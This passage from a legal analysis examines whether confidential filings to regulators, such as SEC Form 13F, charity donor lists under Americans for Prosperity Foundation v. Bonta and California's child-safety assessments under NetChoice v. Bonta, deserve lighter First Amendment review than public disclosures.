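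The court applied a lenient test, rational-basis review, citing *Zauderer*, which concerned advertisements, and *Rowe*, which concerned disclosures to business customers. Neither case involved confidential reports to a regulator. If rational-basis review was appropriate in *Rowe*, it cannot depend on only a regulator seeing the disclosure. The most likely reading of *Full Value* is that the case was already easy, and that disclosure only to the SEC made it easier.

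The ruling is also narrower than its last paragraph suggests, because Full Value was asking the SEC for a favor and the court approved the demand for information as a way of deciding whether to grant it. Many confidential filings have a different purpose. Advisers to private investment funds, for example, file Form PF, which BCLP's *SEC and CFTC Propose Significant Rollback of Form PF Reporting Requirements* describes as giving regulators confidential information to help them monitor risks to the financial system. The court's comparison with tax returns suggests that it would have upheld such a form, since neither these advisers nor taxpayers are asking for a favor, but it did not have to decide.

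In one respect, the ruling goes further than the cases about names and sums of money. To request confidential treatment, a manager has to describe a strategy in writing and argue that publication would cause harm. The judges mentioned this requirement but did not treat it as a reason for stricter review. Still, it is much less objectionable than having to argue the government's side, because the manager is using its own words to argue for something it wants.

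### Reasons to give the audience weight

One reason is that a company does not publicly endorse anything when it reports to a regulator. An SEC official who reads a list of shares on Form 13F knows that the law required it and does not treat it as a statement of the manager's beliefs. That would be nearly as true if the public read the form, because investors also know why managers file it. And if a law does require a statement of belief, keeping the statement confidential does little to justify the law, because the wrong in *Barnette* was the forced declaration itself.

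A better reason is that a confidential filing cannot easily distort public debate. When a government makes a company print a warning, it uses the company's voice and packaging to persuade the company's customers. It cannot use a confidential filing that way, whatever the filing contains, because the customers never see it.

The argument depends on the document staying private. The Ninth Circuit points out that public-records laws may open a report to the public even when the law requiring the report does not call for publication. An agency's habit of withholding reports therefore protects confidentiality much less than a statute that forbids their release. Debate could also suffer indirectly, because a company that has given officials a frank account of its problems may become more guarded in public for fear that they will compare the two versions. *Full Value* does not indicate how often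 this happens.

Secrecy also reduces commercial harm, which was Full Value's concern from the start. If only the SEC knows what the firm is buying, other investors cannot bid up the price. However, the rule against compelled speech does not exist to protect profits. George Maynard, for example, lost no business because of New Hampshire's motto. Commercial harm matters mainly after a court has chosen a test. Reducing that harm through confidentiality can help a government pass *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, but it does not explain why a court should choose a lenient test.

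### Reasons to discount it

The simplest objection is that a company filing confidentially is still compelled to speak. The Supreme Court did not limit the right recognized in *Wooley* to public speech. A company that must describe its plans has to decide what it thinks, commit itself to one version and risk punishment for getting it wrong. Keeping the filing confidential does little to reduce that burden, though the burden is trivial for a list of shares.

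A more serious objection is that a regulator can investigate or fine the company whose report it reads, while rival investors could only cost Full Value money. A company that fears officials more than the public gains little from a law that lets only officials read its report. It may even be worse off, because outsiders cannot see how officials use the information. The D.C. Circuit did not consider this danger. Full Value's stated reasons for secrecy concerned other investors, even though its head had just beaten the SEC in court.

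Officials are often entitled to use a report against the company that filed it. The majority in *Rowe* observed that governments use tax returns "to the obvious disadvantage of the taxpayer." If the SEC finds evidence of fraud in a filing, it should act on that evidence. The objection is much stronger when a report concerns something that government has no power to forbid, such as a newspaper's choice of stories. An official who dislikes those choices can still hint at an investigation or a delayed permit, and knowing more about how the editors make decisions would make such hints more effective. The Ninth Circuit gave confidentiality much less weight in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), where it applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports about online risks to children.

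The case for leniency is therefore strongest when an agency collects facts to enforce rules that it may lawfully make. Form 13F fits that description well, and the SEC would have had a good case even without the promise of secrecy.

### The conflict-minerals label

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), which reaffirmed a 2014 ruling, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down part of a different SEC reporting requirement. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were financing a war through the trade in gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether their products contained such minerals. If a company had reason to believe its minerals might have come from the DRC or a neighboring country, it had to trace them. If it still had reason to believe so afterward, it had to file a report with the SEC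 and post it on its website. The report had to list the products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'"

The manufacturers' First Amendment claim challenged only that phrase, not the duty to trace the minerals or to name the products. Their lawyer confirmed at oral argument that they objected to the phrase in the SEC report as well as on the website, and the court ruled for them on both.

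Judge Raymond Randolph wrote in 2014 that the label was a metaphor for moral responsibility, which made a company "confess blood on its hands." He also refused to relax the test just because the rule was part of securities law, reasoning that Congress could then make companies report the political ideologies of their board members. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the SEC had no evidence that milder measures would fail. For example, companies could describe the products in their own words, or the SEC could compile its own list from the information that companies gave it.

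Later that year the full D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on meat and held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception. That removed one of the grounds for the conflict-minerals ruling, so the panel reheard the case. In 2015 it reached the same result, deciding that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale. It added that the SEC had only speculated that the rule would reduce violence, and that the required phrase was not "purely factual and uncontroversial" in any event.

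Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the phrase had a precise legal definition and that a company could add whatever explanation it liked. He also found it odd that, under the majority's approach, a statement would get lenient review if printed on every package but stricter review if it appeared in a yearly report on a website, although most companies would much prefer the website. The majority blamed this anomaly on the meat-label decision.

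The result is consistent with *Full Value*, even though the court struck down the label in the report to the SEC as well, because that report was not confidential. The company had to post the same document on its website for investors and consumers to read. The majority relied heavily on the presence of those readers. It objected that a company had to "tell consumers" that its products were tainted, and it agreed with the manufacturers that making a company "publicly condemn itself" made the requirement more offensive. The decision shows that requiring companies to file a loaded statement with a regulator is not enough to make the requirement constitutional, but it leaves open what would happen if the regulator were the only reader.

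The court's suggestion that the SEC could compile its own list assumes that companies would supply the facts, much as *Riley* did with the fundraisers' forms. This alternative may be less practical than the judges supposed. Congress had told the Commerce Department to list the plants that process conflict minerals, but the department admitted that it could not tell which of them were helping to finance the war.

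Confidential filing would not have saved the companies much money. The SEC estimated that the rule would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year afterward. Much of that must have been the cost of tracing minerals through long supply chains, which companies would have had to do even if only the SEC saw the results. But confidential filing would have left the SEC with little reason to require the phrase, because an agency that has the facts about a supply chain can apply the label itself and learns nothing more when the company does it.

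## Donor lists filed with California: Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021)

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that California violated the First Amendment by requiring every charity that raised money in the state to send the attorney general a list of its largest donors, even though the attorney general had promised to keep the lists secret. Ten years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had written that "[m]ere disclosure" to the SEC raised no First Amendment concerns. *Bonta* protects freedom of association rather than the right not to speak, so it does not directly cover a company's report about its products. But it rules out the simplest defense of confidential filings, that a report cannot burden First Amendment rights if only officials read it.

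### Schedule B and the promise of secrecy

Tax-exempt charities file Form 990 with the IRS each year. The form describes their mission, leadership and finances, and anyone may read it. An attachment, Schedule B, lists the name, address and total gifts of each donor who gave more than $5,000 that year or, for some charities, more than 2 percent of all contributions. Federal law forbids the IRS from releasing Schedule B.

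California's attorney general polices charities for fraud, such as directors diverting donations to themselves. More than 100,000 charities were registered with the office, and about 60,000 renewed each year. A state regulation required them to attach a complete copy of Form 990, including Schedule B. The office's policy was to keep the schedules off its public website, and in 2016, after the lawsuits had begun, it made them confidential by regulation. Missouri Southern State University notes that the regulation still allowed release in an enforcement proceeding or under a search warrant.

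Two conservative charities refused to comply. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, whose best-known associates were the industrialists Charles and David Koch, promotes free markets and limited government. The Thomas More Law Center is a public-interest law firm that opposes abortion and litigates for religious freedom. From 2001, both groups renewed their registrations without naming their donors, and for years the attorney general's office did not object. In 2010, the office began sending thousands of letters to charities that had left out the schedule. It eventually threatened to suspend the two groups' registrations and fine their directors and officers. Both groups sued, arguing that disclosure would expose donors to reprisals and make them less likely to give.

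### What the trials found

Most of the evidence about how California used the lists comes from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Kamala Harris* (2016), named for the attorney general at the time. A supervising auditor testified that the attorney general's office had conducted about 540 investigations of charities in ten years and had used a Schedule B in five. Investigators could not recall whether they had the unredacted schedule before any of those five began. The auditor had found wrongdoing at charities without using a Schedule B, and had audited charities for years before the form existed. The judge found no "single, concrete instance" in which collecting a schedule before an investigation had helped the office enforce the law.

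The same testimony appears in the companion ruling, *Thomas More Law Center v. Kamala Harris* (2016, available on Justia), but the court also wrote there that it did not doubt that the attorney general used the schedules. The evidence therefore showed that the office could manage without collecting every list in advance, not that the lists were useless.

The evidence on secrecy was worse for the state. About 90 percent of renewals arrived on paper, and staff had to scan them and tag the confidential pages. A former registrar called this "very tedious, very boring work." The Foundation eventually found 1,778 confidential schedules on the office's public website, including 38 the day before its trial. One schedule gave the names and addresses of hundreds of donors to Planned Parenthood's California affiliates. The Foundation's expert witness also found that changing a digit in a web address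 gave access to hundreds of thousands of confidential documents.

Witnesses then described what had happened to people publicly known as the Foundation's supporters. Protesters in Michigan cut the ropes of a large tent, which collapsed with supporters inside. A contractor working at the Foundation's headquarters posted online that he could easily slit the chief executive's throat. About 130 people picketed stores owned by Art Pope, a major donor, who also received death threats and considered ending his support. The trial court barred California from demanding either group's schedules.

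In 2018 the Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that collecting the schedules in advance made investigations more efficient and that new safeguards had made another leak unlikely. The office now searched the text of forms before posting them and ran automated scans for any schedule posted by mistake. Smith (2021), in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, mocks the court for observing in the state's defense that "[n]othing is perfectly secure on the internet." Smith chairs an advocacy group that had also sued over the rule, which helps explain the hostility. But the remark helps the donors more than the state, because the court was conceding that even a careful agency may lose control of a list.

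### From membership lists to campaign donors

The Supreme Court first protected such lists during the struggle over segregation. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general was investigating whether the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, had broken the state's registration law for out-of-state corporations. He demanded the names and addresses of its members in Alabama. The NAACP refused, and the state courts held it in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958).

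The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021) explains that the Court considered both the harm of disclosure and the state's need for it. People whose membership became known had lost jobs and faced threats, so disclosure would drive members away. Alabama's need was slight because the NAACP had already admitted operating there and had supplied its officers' names, membership size and dues. Two years later, in a case from Little Rock, the Court again refused to let a government obtain membership lists without what Justia's *Right of Association* calls a "subordinating interest," one that outweighs the harm.

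*Shelton v. Tucker* (1960) is the most useful of these precedents on confidential filings. Arkansas made public-school teachers list every organization they had belonged to or regularly supported in the previous five years. The Supreme Court accepted that a state may investigate its teachers' fitness, but held that it could not use means that "broadly stifle" personal liberties when narrower means would work. The lists went to school authorities rather than to the public, but the Court thought teachers would still feel constant pressure to avoid any group that might displease the people who controlled their careers.

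The Arkansas case is only partly comparable to California's. The teachers also had reason to fear that their lists would become public, and the officials who read the lists decided whom to hire. A state attorney general normally has no such power over a charity's donors.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) extended the protection from members to donors and called the test "exacting scrutiny." Federal law required political candidates and committees to report everyone who gave them more than $100 in a year, and required the Federal Election Commission to publish the names. The Court upheld the law because it informed voters about who was financing candidates, deterred corruption and helped officials enforce contribution limits. The challengers had no evidence of reprisals like those against the NAACP, but the Court said a small party with such evidence could seek an exemption.

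The Court upheld the law in *Buckley*, which made donors' names public, but later struck down California's requirement that charities report them confidentially to the state. Publicity increases the harm to donors, but it also allowed the law in *Buckley* to inform voters and discourage corruption. A state that promises confidentiality can't rely on those justifications, so it has to show that its own officials need the information, which California could not do.

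### How the justices divided

In the opinions, which FindLaw reprints, the majority agreed on the result and disagreed about the test. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Court, but only two justices joined the part of his opinion that chose exacting scrutiny.

| Issue | Roberts, Kavanaugh, Barrett | Alito, Gorsuch | Thomas | Sotomayor, Breyer, Kagan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which test applies? | Exacting scrutiny | Left open: the rule fails either test | Strict scrutiny | A looser form of exacting scrutiny |
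| Does exacting scrutiny always require narrow tailoring? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only when the burden is severe |
| Does California's rule pass? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is the rule invalid on its face? | Yes | Yes | No, courts may only protect the parties who sued | No |
| Does secrecy remove the burden on donors? | No | No | Did not join this part | Yes, nearly all of it |

Six justices in a sense supported "exacting scrutiny", since the dissenters also used that name, but they meant different things by it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought that how closely a law must fit its purpose should depend on how badly disclosure would hurt people, so a law that hurts hardly anyone needs only a loose connection to its purpose. The six justices in the majority held that the government must always tailor its demand narrowly, in proportion to the interest it serves.

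Roberts's plurality would apply exacting scrutiny to compelled disclosure generally, not only in election cases like *Buckley*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that he was "not prepared at this time" to hold that one standard governs all disclosure requirements, because strict scrutiny, which is harder for regulators to satisfy, might sometimes be appropriate. As a result, no majority adopted exacting scrutiny as a universal rule for reports to government.

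Five justices held the rule invalid for every charity in California, even though many of those charities are uncontroversial. Sotomayor found it hard to believe that donors to a Little League team or a horticultural society would give less because the attorney general's staff could see their names. She cited a study in which anonymous gifts made up less than 1 percent of donations to three universities and law schools.

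The majority replied that the rule's defect was the same for every charity. California did not use any charity's schedule to start an investigation, and it had not considered alternatives for any of them. Roberts also pointed to the hundreds of organizations that filed briefs supporting the two plaintiffs, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Zionist Organization of America and a public broadcaster in Reno. That reasoning makes a facial challenge much easier where an agency collects the same information from everyone for the same inadequate reason. It is less helpful against a law whose burdens and benefits differ widely among the companies it covers, a situation the Court later told lower courts to examine in *Moody*.

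### Disclosure to the government alone

California argued that its promise of secrecy kept the burden on donors small. Citing *Shelton*, the Court wrote that a demand for names can deter people from joining or supporting a group even when there is "no disclosure to the general public." It added that assurances of confidentiality "may reduce the burden" of disclosure to the state but "do not eliminate it."

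That wording gives confidentiality some weight. The official summary at the head of the decision, which Justia reproduces, states more flatly that the absence of public disclosure "does not make a difference in these cases," but the Court's reporter writes the summary, and it is not part of the opinion. Under the opinion, a government can argue that confidentiality lightens the burden, provided that it can also justify the demand. The passage is in the part of the opinion on facial invalidity, which Justice Clarence Thomas did not join. It therefore has the support of five justices rather than six, which is still enough to bind lower courts.

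The Court did not specify why a donor should worry about a list that only officials can read. The donor may fear that the list will leak, and better security would reduce that risk. Or the donor may fear the officials themselves, as the Arkansas teachers feared those who hired them, in which case better security would help very little. The California record supported the first fear much more than the second. Sotomayor accepted that the plaintiffs' donors would probably face threats if their names became public, but saw no proof that they would suffer reprisals if the names stayed with a few state employees.

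She was right about the evidence, but the majority largely avoided disputing her point by changing what a challenger has to prove. A court first asks whether the demand is narrowly tailored. If it is, the challenger may have to show that many donors would face harassment. If it is not, the risk of deterring donors is enough, because the state has no good reason to impose even a small risk. Confidentiality mostly affects the size of the burden, so it helps a well-tailored reporting requirement more than a poorly tailored one.

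The Court addressed the leaks in a footnote. It said California's assurances of confidentiality were "not worth much" and deferred to the trial court, which had concluded after two trials that the promise "rings hollow." Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the trial court had never explained why the new safeguards were inadequate. She has a fair point on that narrow question, since an office that has just been embarrassed in court may well become more careful. But donors have to decide whether to give before they can learn whether the safeguards work, and nobody can make a name private again once it has been on the internet.

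The footnote was not essential to the result, because the Court held that even a sound promise of confidentiality leaves some burden. It still matters to other agencies that rely on confidentiality, because a challenger can cite a history of leaks to argue that a court should treat the filing almost as if it were public. Even an agency with a spotless record must show why it needs the information. California was sorting tens of thousands of mostly paper filings a year, under a secrecy rule that the attorney general's office had written and could presumably have rewritten. An agency that received a few dozen electronic reports and was barred by statute from releasing them could make a much more convincing promise.

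### Why a subpoena would have been less intrusive

The Court held that to justify collecting every charity's schedule, California had to "demonstrate its need for universal production in light of any less intrusive alternatives." One obvious alternative was to wait until the state had some reason to investigate a charity and then request its donor list by audit letter or subpoena. That charity would still disclose the same names to the same officials, but donors to the tens of thousands of charities that nobody had complained about would keep their privacy.

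California replied that requesting lists case by case was slow and might tip off a dishonest charity, which could then destroy evidence. The Court rejected both arguments largely on the facts. The Attorney General's office had never considered alternatives, and one official testified to seeing "no reason to change what we've been doing." The office usually sent a broad audit letter early in an investigation, which would already alert the charity. Even if surprise mattered in a few cases, that could not justify collecting lists from every charity. The Court concluded that the state's real interest was convenience, which was too weak to outweigh the burden on donors.

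The dissent, by contrast, described an office that received up to 100 complaints about charities a month and had too few staff to audit them all. A subpoena had to pass through several layers of review. One head of the charities section had said that targets had hidden assets or tampered with evidence "several times" after a warning. Another leader said that she used Schedule B "[a]ll the time" when deciding whether to pursue a complaint. When the office suspected serious fraud, it sometimes got a court to freeze the charity's assets before contacting the charity. This evidence suggests that advance collection had some value, but it did not persuade the trial judge, and appeals courts are supposed to accept a trial judge's factual findings unless they are clearly wrong.

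Subpoenas were a workable alternative in California for reasons that do not apply to every reporting requirement. Charities already prepare Schedule B for the IRS, so the document exists before the state asks for it. The Attorney General's investigations also began with complaints, so the office would know which charities to subpoena. Many other reporting requirements exist so that an agency learns of things it would not otherwise discover. A subpoena cannot replace a rule that factories report chemical spills, for example, because the agency would not know a spill had happened. A government defending that kind of rule against a *Bonta* argument could say that it needs the reports to detect the problem, which is a much stronger justification than efficiency.

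### Donor lists since 2021

The decision quickly affected other states. In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York had upheld that state's demand for Schedule B, in large part because New York's policy was to keep the schedules confidential. The Congressional Research Service observed that *Bonta* gave charities new grounds to challenge such rules, since confidentiality alone no longer justified them. In a brief joined by 17 other states, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) wrote that every state now regulates nonprofits without requiring them to report their donors' names. Regulators evidently adjusted, which lends some support to the majority's view that routine collection was a convenience.

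In *First Choice*, the 2026 case about anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New Jersey, the state had used a subpoena, the tool that the *Bonta* majority recommended. According to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the state's attorney general had set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force," issued a consumer alert about centers that allegedly misled women, and then subpoenaed one organization. The subpoena demanded donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), a blog post on the ruling, explains that the state wanted to contact a sample of donors to learn whether they had wrongly believed that the centers provided abortions.

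Lower federal courts dismissed the lawsuit as premature because no state court had yet ordered the organization to comply with the subpoena. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed, noting that the subpoena "commanded" compliance and threatened penalties. The Court drew on *NAACP v. Alabama* and *Bonta* for the idea that a demand for names can itself discourage association.

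In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), as King & Spalding points out, the Court decided only that the organization had standing, meaning that it had suffered the kind of injury that allows a party to sue in federal court. The Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Some accounts have exaggerated the result, including Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026), which reported that the justices had found a likely First Amendment violation.

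*First Choice* nevertheless qualifies the advice in *Bonta*. A targeted subpoena is less intrusive than collecting every list, but it still burdens association. It may even be more threatening in one respect, because a charity that receives a subpoena from a strike force has reason to think officials have singled it out, unlike one that files a form along with 60,000 others. But New Jersey can connect its demand to a specific suspicion about one organization, which California could never do for most of its lists.

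The largest pending test concerns the IRS's own donor-reporting requirement. Charities already gave the IRS the document California demanded, so the *Bonta* majority had to explain why California could not demand it too. The majority reasoned that each additional demand adds to the risk of deterring donors, and that collecting revenue and granting tax exemptions "may raise issues" that California's rule did not. The federal government had argued in the case that reporting donors to the IRS is a fair condition of a tax benefit. The decision left the federal requirement in place without approving it.

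The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio policy group, sued the IRS in December 2022 to end the requirement. The institute says that the IRS audited it in 2013, shortly after it campaigned against expanding Medicaid, and that some donors then stopped giving or switched to small, anonymous cash gifts because they feared being audited themselves. The donors only suspected that the audit was retaliation, and this account comes from the institute, which is a party to the lawsuit.

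This case also involves leaks. *Buckeye Institute v. Internal Revenue Service*, a case page by FIRE, a free-speech group that supports the institute, reports that the IRS has acknowledged numerous unlawful disclosures of donor information. In 2023 the trial court held that exacting scrutiny applies to the federal requirement and refused to rule for either side without a trial. The government then appealed the choice of test to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio.

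The Sixth Circuit heard argument on April 29, 2026, the day the Supreme Court decided *First Choice*. Twelve days later, The Buckeye Institute (2026) sent the judges a letter citing the new ruling as support for applying exacting scrutiny broadly to demands for donor information. The appeal was still undecided in July, when Loeb & Loeb (2026) published a panelist's view that, if exacting scrutiny applies, the central issue will be whether the IRS actually uses the lists to enforce tax law. If the IRS does not, the federal requirement has the same weakness as California's, except that Congress attached it to a valuable exemption.

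### Does the ruling reach company reports?

The argument for applying *Bonta* to companies relies on the parts of the opinion that are not specific to donors. The Court refused to accept administrative convenience as a justification, expected the state to have considered alternatives, and rejected confidentiality as a complete answer. A company could make each of these arguments about a report on its own operations. A company that publicly criticizes its regulator may also fear what officials will do with a candid filing, much as donors do. The decision has already had some influence outside disputes about association, since the Ninth Circuit cited it in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a compelled-speech case.

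Lower courts do not have to accept the description of the ruling in Sotomayor's dissent, though companies may be tempted to quote it. She warned that the ruling "marks reporting and disclosure requirements with a bull's-eye" and would let regulated organizations escape their duties by "vaguely waving" at privacy. Dissenters often describe a decision as broadly as possible in order to criticize it.

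The argument against extending *Bonta* begins with the injury in that case, which was that disclosure would frighten supporters away from a cause. A company that reports a product defect may lose customers if the report becomes public, but those customers are buying a product rather than supporting a cause, and the Constitution does not protect a seller's wish to keep them uninformed. The company avoids even that loss if the report stays confidential, whereas a donor who fears the attorney general still has a reason to stop giving when the donor list is kept from the public.

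The Congressional Research Service similarly suggests that commercial disclosures about a company's own products or services may qualify for more lenient review than exacting scrutiny, in essence *Zauderer* review. The Volokh Conspiracy post *S. Ct. Strikes Down California Requirement that Charitable Organizations Disclose Major Donors* also interprets the decision as closely tied to the facts of California's scheme and as leaving many other disclosure requirements in place.

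The practical consequences also weigh against reading *Bonta* broadly. If every mandatory report had to pass exacting scrutiny, agencies would have to show that they use the information in each one and that a milder demand would not suffice. Judges would have to examine thousands of routine rules that, according to the concurrence in *Rowe*, need little analysis. Nothing in *Bonta* suggests that the majority wanted this result, and its care in distinguishing tax collection suggests otherwise.

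Law firms have read *First Choice* with similar caution. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections, Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) says the ruling most deserves the attention of universities, hospitals, advocacy groups and others that hold sensitive data on donors, members or supporters. King & Spalding thinks the ruling may give businesses more leverage to narrow an official demand or obtain confidentiality protections, but only when the demand affects speech, association or another protected right.

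The arguments against extending *Bonta* to company reports in general are stronger than those in favor. But some company reports reveal associations, and *Bonta* applies directly to those. A rule requiring a business to identify the advocacy groups it funds would raise the same problem as Schedule B, even if only the regulator saw the names. The D.C. Circuit's statement that disclosure to the SEC alone raises no First Amendment concerns therefore cannot be true of every filing. It remains plausible for a list of shares, which was all that *Full Value* concerned.

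The decision may still help a company with no association to protect if the company can persuade a court to apply intermediate scrutiny. The majority took its description of narrow tailoring from a line of cases that includes *Board of Trustees v. Fox*, a 1989 decision about commercial speech. The tests in *Bonta* and *Fox* both require a reasonable fit, in proportion to the government's purpose, but not the least restrictive means. A company could therefore cite California's unused lists and its failure to consider subpoenas as examples of a poor fit. Under rational-basis review, which the D.C. Circuit applied in *Full Value*, the same evidence would probably not matter, because a legislature may choose an inefficient way to gather information as long as the choice is rational.

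## Reports about online content: NetChoice v. Bonta and Washington Post v. McManus

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit case, California again unsuccessfully defended a reporting requirement by pointing out that only officials would see the reports. The law required online businesses to assess the harm that their services might do to children. The claim concerned compelled speech rather than association, and the court applied strict scrutiny. In the Fourth Circuit's *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), newspapers defeated a Maryland law that required them to keep records of political advertising for state inspectors. Both laws demanded reports about speech that government has little power to restrict, unlike reports about cash payments or shareholdings.

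### Assessments of harm to children

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It covers businesses whose online services, products or features are likely to attract users under 18. For each such offering, the business had to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment that identified any risk of "material detriment to children" from the way it managed data.

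Despite that reference to data, most of the assessment was about what children might see and whom they might meet. Several of the Act's eight questions asked whether the design could expose children to harmful or "potentially harmful" content, contacts or conduct. Others asked whether algorithms or targeted advertising could harm children, whether the product used features that kept children on it longer, and whether and why it collected sensitive personal information. The business then had to draw up a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks it had found, before any child used the product.

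California's attorney general could demand, in writing, a list of a company's assessments or the assessments themselves. The public could not see the assessments, which remained confidential and privileged after the attorney general received them. A company had to write the assessments in every case but submit them only on demand, so it might have had to write many that nobody outside the company ever read.

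The attorney general also enforced the Act and could seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A business that had substantially complied with its assessment duties had 90 days to correct a violation before the state could sue.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022. The trial judge blocked the whole Act in September 2023. The judge assumed that only intermediate scrutiny applied, because the challenged provisions seemed likely to fail even that test.

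### California's argument from confidentiality

On appeal, California argued that the assessments were incidental to a law about handling data, and that they encouraged companies to look after children's information without making anyone express a message. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that the notices required in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the case about military recruiters, were incidental to a rule about conduct, whereas this provision's main effect was to make companies write something. The court added that a state could not protect such a provision by combining it with others that had nothing to do with speech.

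California also stressed the assessments' confidentiality. The Ninth Circuit replied that the state had cited no authority to explain why confidentiality would make the First Amendment "wholly inapplicable" to a requirement that companies create the reports. It added that the Supreme Court had recognized, in the 2021 case about California's donor lists, that the First Amendment may apply even when a speaker has to disclose something only to the government.

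The Ninth Circuit thus rejected a complete exemption for confidential reports. It did not decide whether courts should review them less strictly than public ones, and nothing in the opinion suggests that California asked for this. The judges also did not discuss *Sindel* or *Full Value*, the decisions on cash payments and investment holdings in which other courts had given weight to the absence of a public audience. *Full Value*, from the D.C. Circuit, is close to the authority that the Ninth Circuit found missing. It would not have bound the Ninth Circuit, and the judges could easily have distinguished a list of shares from an essay on harmful content. Because they did not address the case, the 2024 opinion is a weak basis for saying that the two courts disagree.

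### Whether a freedom-of-association case supports the answer

The donor case does support the limited point for which the Ninth Circuit cited it. A list that only officials read can burden First Amendment rights, so confidentiality does not exempt every report from the First Amendment.

The donor case is much less helpful for measuring the burden on a company, which has no donors to deter. The Ninth Circuit did not claim otherwise. It took nothing else from the case, and it chose strict scrutiny on other grounds instead of borrowing exacting scrutiny.

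One could argue that the donor case applies even more strongly to compelled speech, because secrecy can ease donors' fears, but a company must still make the statement even if it stays confidential. That argument is stronger for a forced declaration of belief, as in *Barnette*, than for a forced display, as in *Wooley*. The California assessments fall between the two, because a company had to commit itself to a view on what harms children, but its customers would never have read it.

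The Ninth Circuit used a closer precedent, but for a different purpose. In *Interstate Circuit v. City of Dallas* (1968), a film exhibitor had to tell the city whether its films were suitable for children, and the Supreme Court treated this as a First Amendment matter. The exhibitor's report to officials on the content of expression clearly resembles the California assessments, but the case did not depend on whether the public would see the report, so it doesn't settle the question of secrecy.

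### Opinions about content, and a duty to act on them

The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny after deciding that the assessments were not commercial speech. In close cases, the court considers whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. It found none of these factors present. Companies had to give opinions on how speech, including other people's, might harm children, and those opinions had no connection to a sale. The opinions were also not "purely factual and uncontroversial," so *Zauderer* did not apply.

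The finding about the second sign is debatable, because the Act required a separate assessment for each product and every assessment would therefore have referred to a particular one. The court replied that companies had to go beyond their products and comment on "highly controversial issues of public concern." That is true of a social network but much less so of an app for practicing multiplication.

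California suggested at oral argument that a company could estimate how likely children were to encounter harmful material without deciding which material was harmful. The judges responded with the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the service, having profiled the student, recommends more material on the subject. Those recommendations are a risk only if the material is harmful, so the company has to decide what kinds of writing about eating disorders are bad for children. It also has to decide what to block before it can reduce children's exposure.

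The court gave two reasons for strict scrutiny. The first was that the Act compelled "a particular message about controversial issues." This description is strained, because California had not told companies what to conclude. Later in the same opinion, the court criticized the state for letting companies decide what harms children.

The second, stronger reason is that the Act turned companies into censors. Once a company had written that some kind of post was harmful, it had to plan how to keep children away from it, and the official who could read the assessment could also sue. Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief in the case, writes in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that if a company recorded a risk, enforcers could say it knew of the danger and did too little. If it recorded none, they could say it had done the assessment badly. The safest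 course would therefore be to remove anything doubtful.

Confidentiality does not protect against that kind of pressure, and a teenager whose posts disappeared from other teenagers' feeds could not read the assessment that led to this.

Under strict scrutiny, California had to show that the assessments were the least restrictive way to protect children. The state said it wanted to keep services from pushing unwanted material at children, such as videos that promote self-harm. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out in a brief that "potentially harmful" material could also include mental-health forums, news about school shootings and war, and young people's own posts about a death in the family or a rejection from college. The judges thought the state could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught parents and children to use them, and relied on existing criminal law.

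Those alternatives are milder, but it is doubtful that they would work as well, and the court cited no evidence that they would. The court also suggested, more practically, that California could have required disclosures about data practices and product design without mentioning harmful content. Two of the eight questions, on features that prolong use and on sensitive personal information, came close to this. The Ninth Circuit left open whether an assessment limited to those two would be constitutional.

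The court considered confidentiality again at this stage, and this time accepted that it might show "a degree of narrow tailoring," since it made the duty to address controversial issues less burdensome. But the court observed that confidentiality might also make the assessments less effective at informing the public about how companies use children's data.

Publication increases the burden, but secrecy reduces the benefit only when a law is meant to inform the public. California defended the assessments mainly as a way to make companies think about risks in advance, which they can do equally well in private. An agency that needs a report for its own work could also argue that keeping it confidential doesn't make it less useful.

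### Risks that "might not create a problem"

The Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology warned in a brief that a ruling against the assessments would endanger similar ones elsewhere, including those under California's general consumer-privacy law. The Ninth Circuit replied that the two laws were "vastly different in kind." A regulation under the privacy law requires businesses that handle the personal information of at least ten million consumers a year to disclose how many people asked to see, correct or delete their data, and how many opted out of its sale. The judges called this "purely factual information," a "far cry" from an opinion on whether a service harms children.

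The court added that requiring a company to measure and report to the government "certain types of risks" that its services might create "might not create a problem." It objected to the Act because the risk companies had to report was "the risk that children will be exposed to disfavored speech online."

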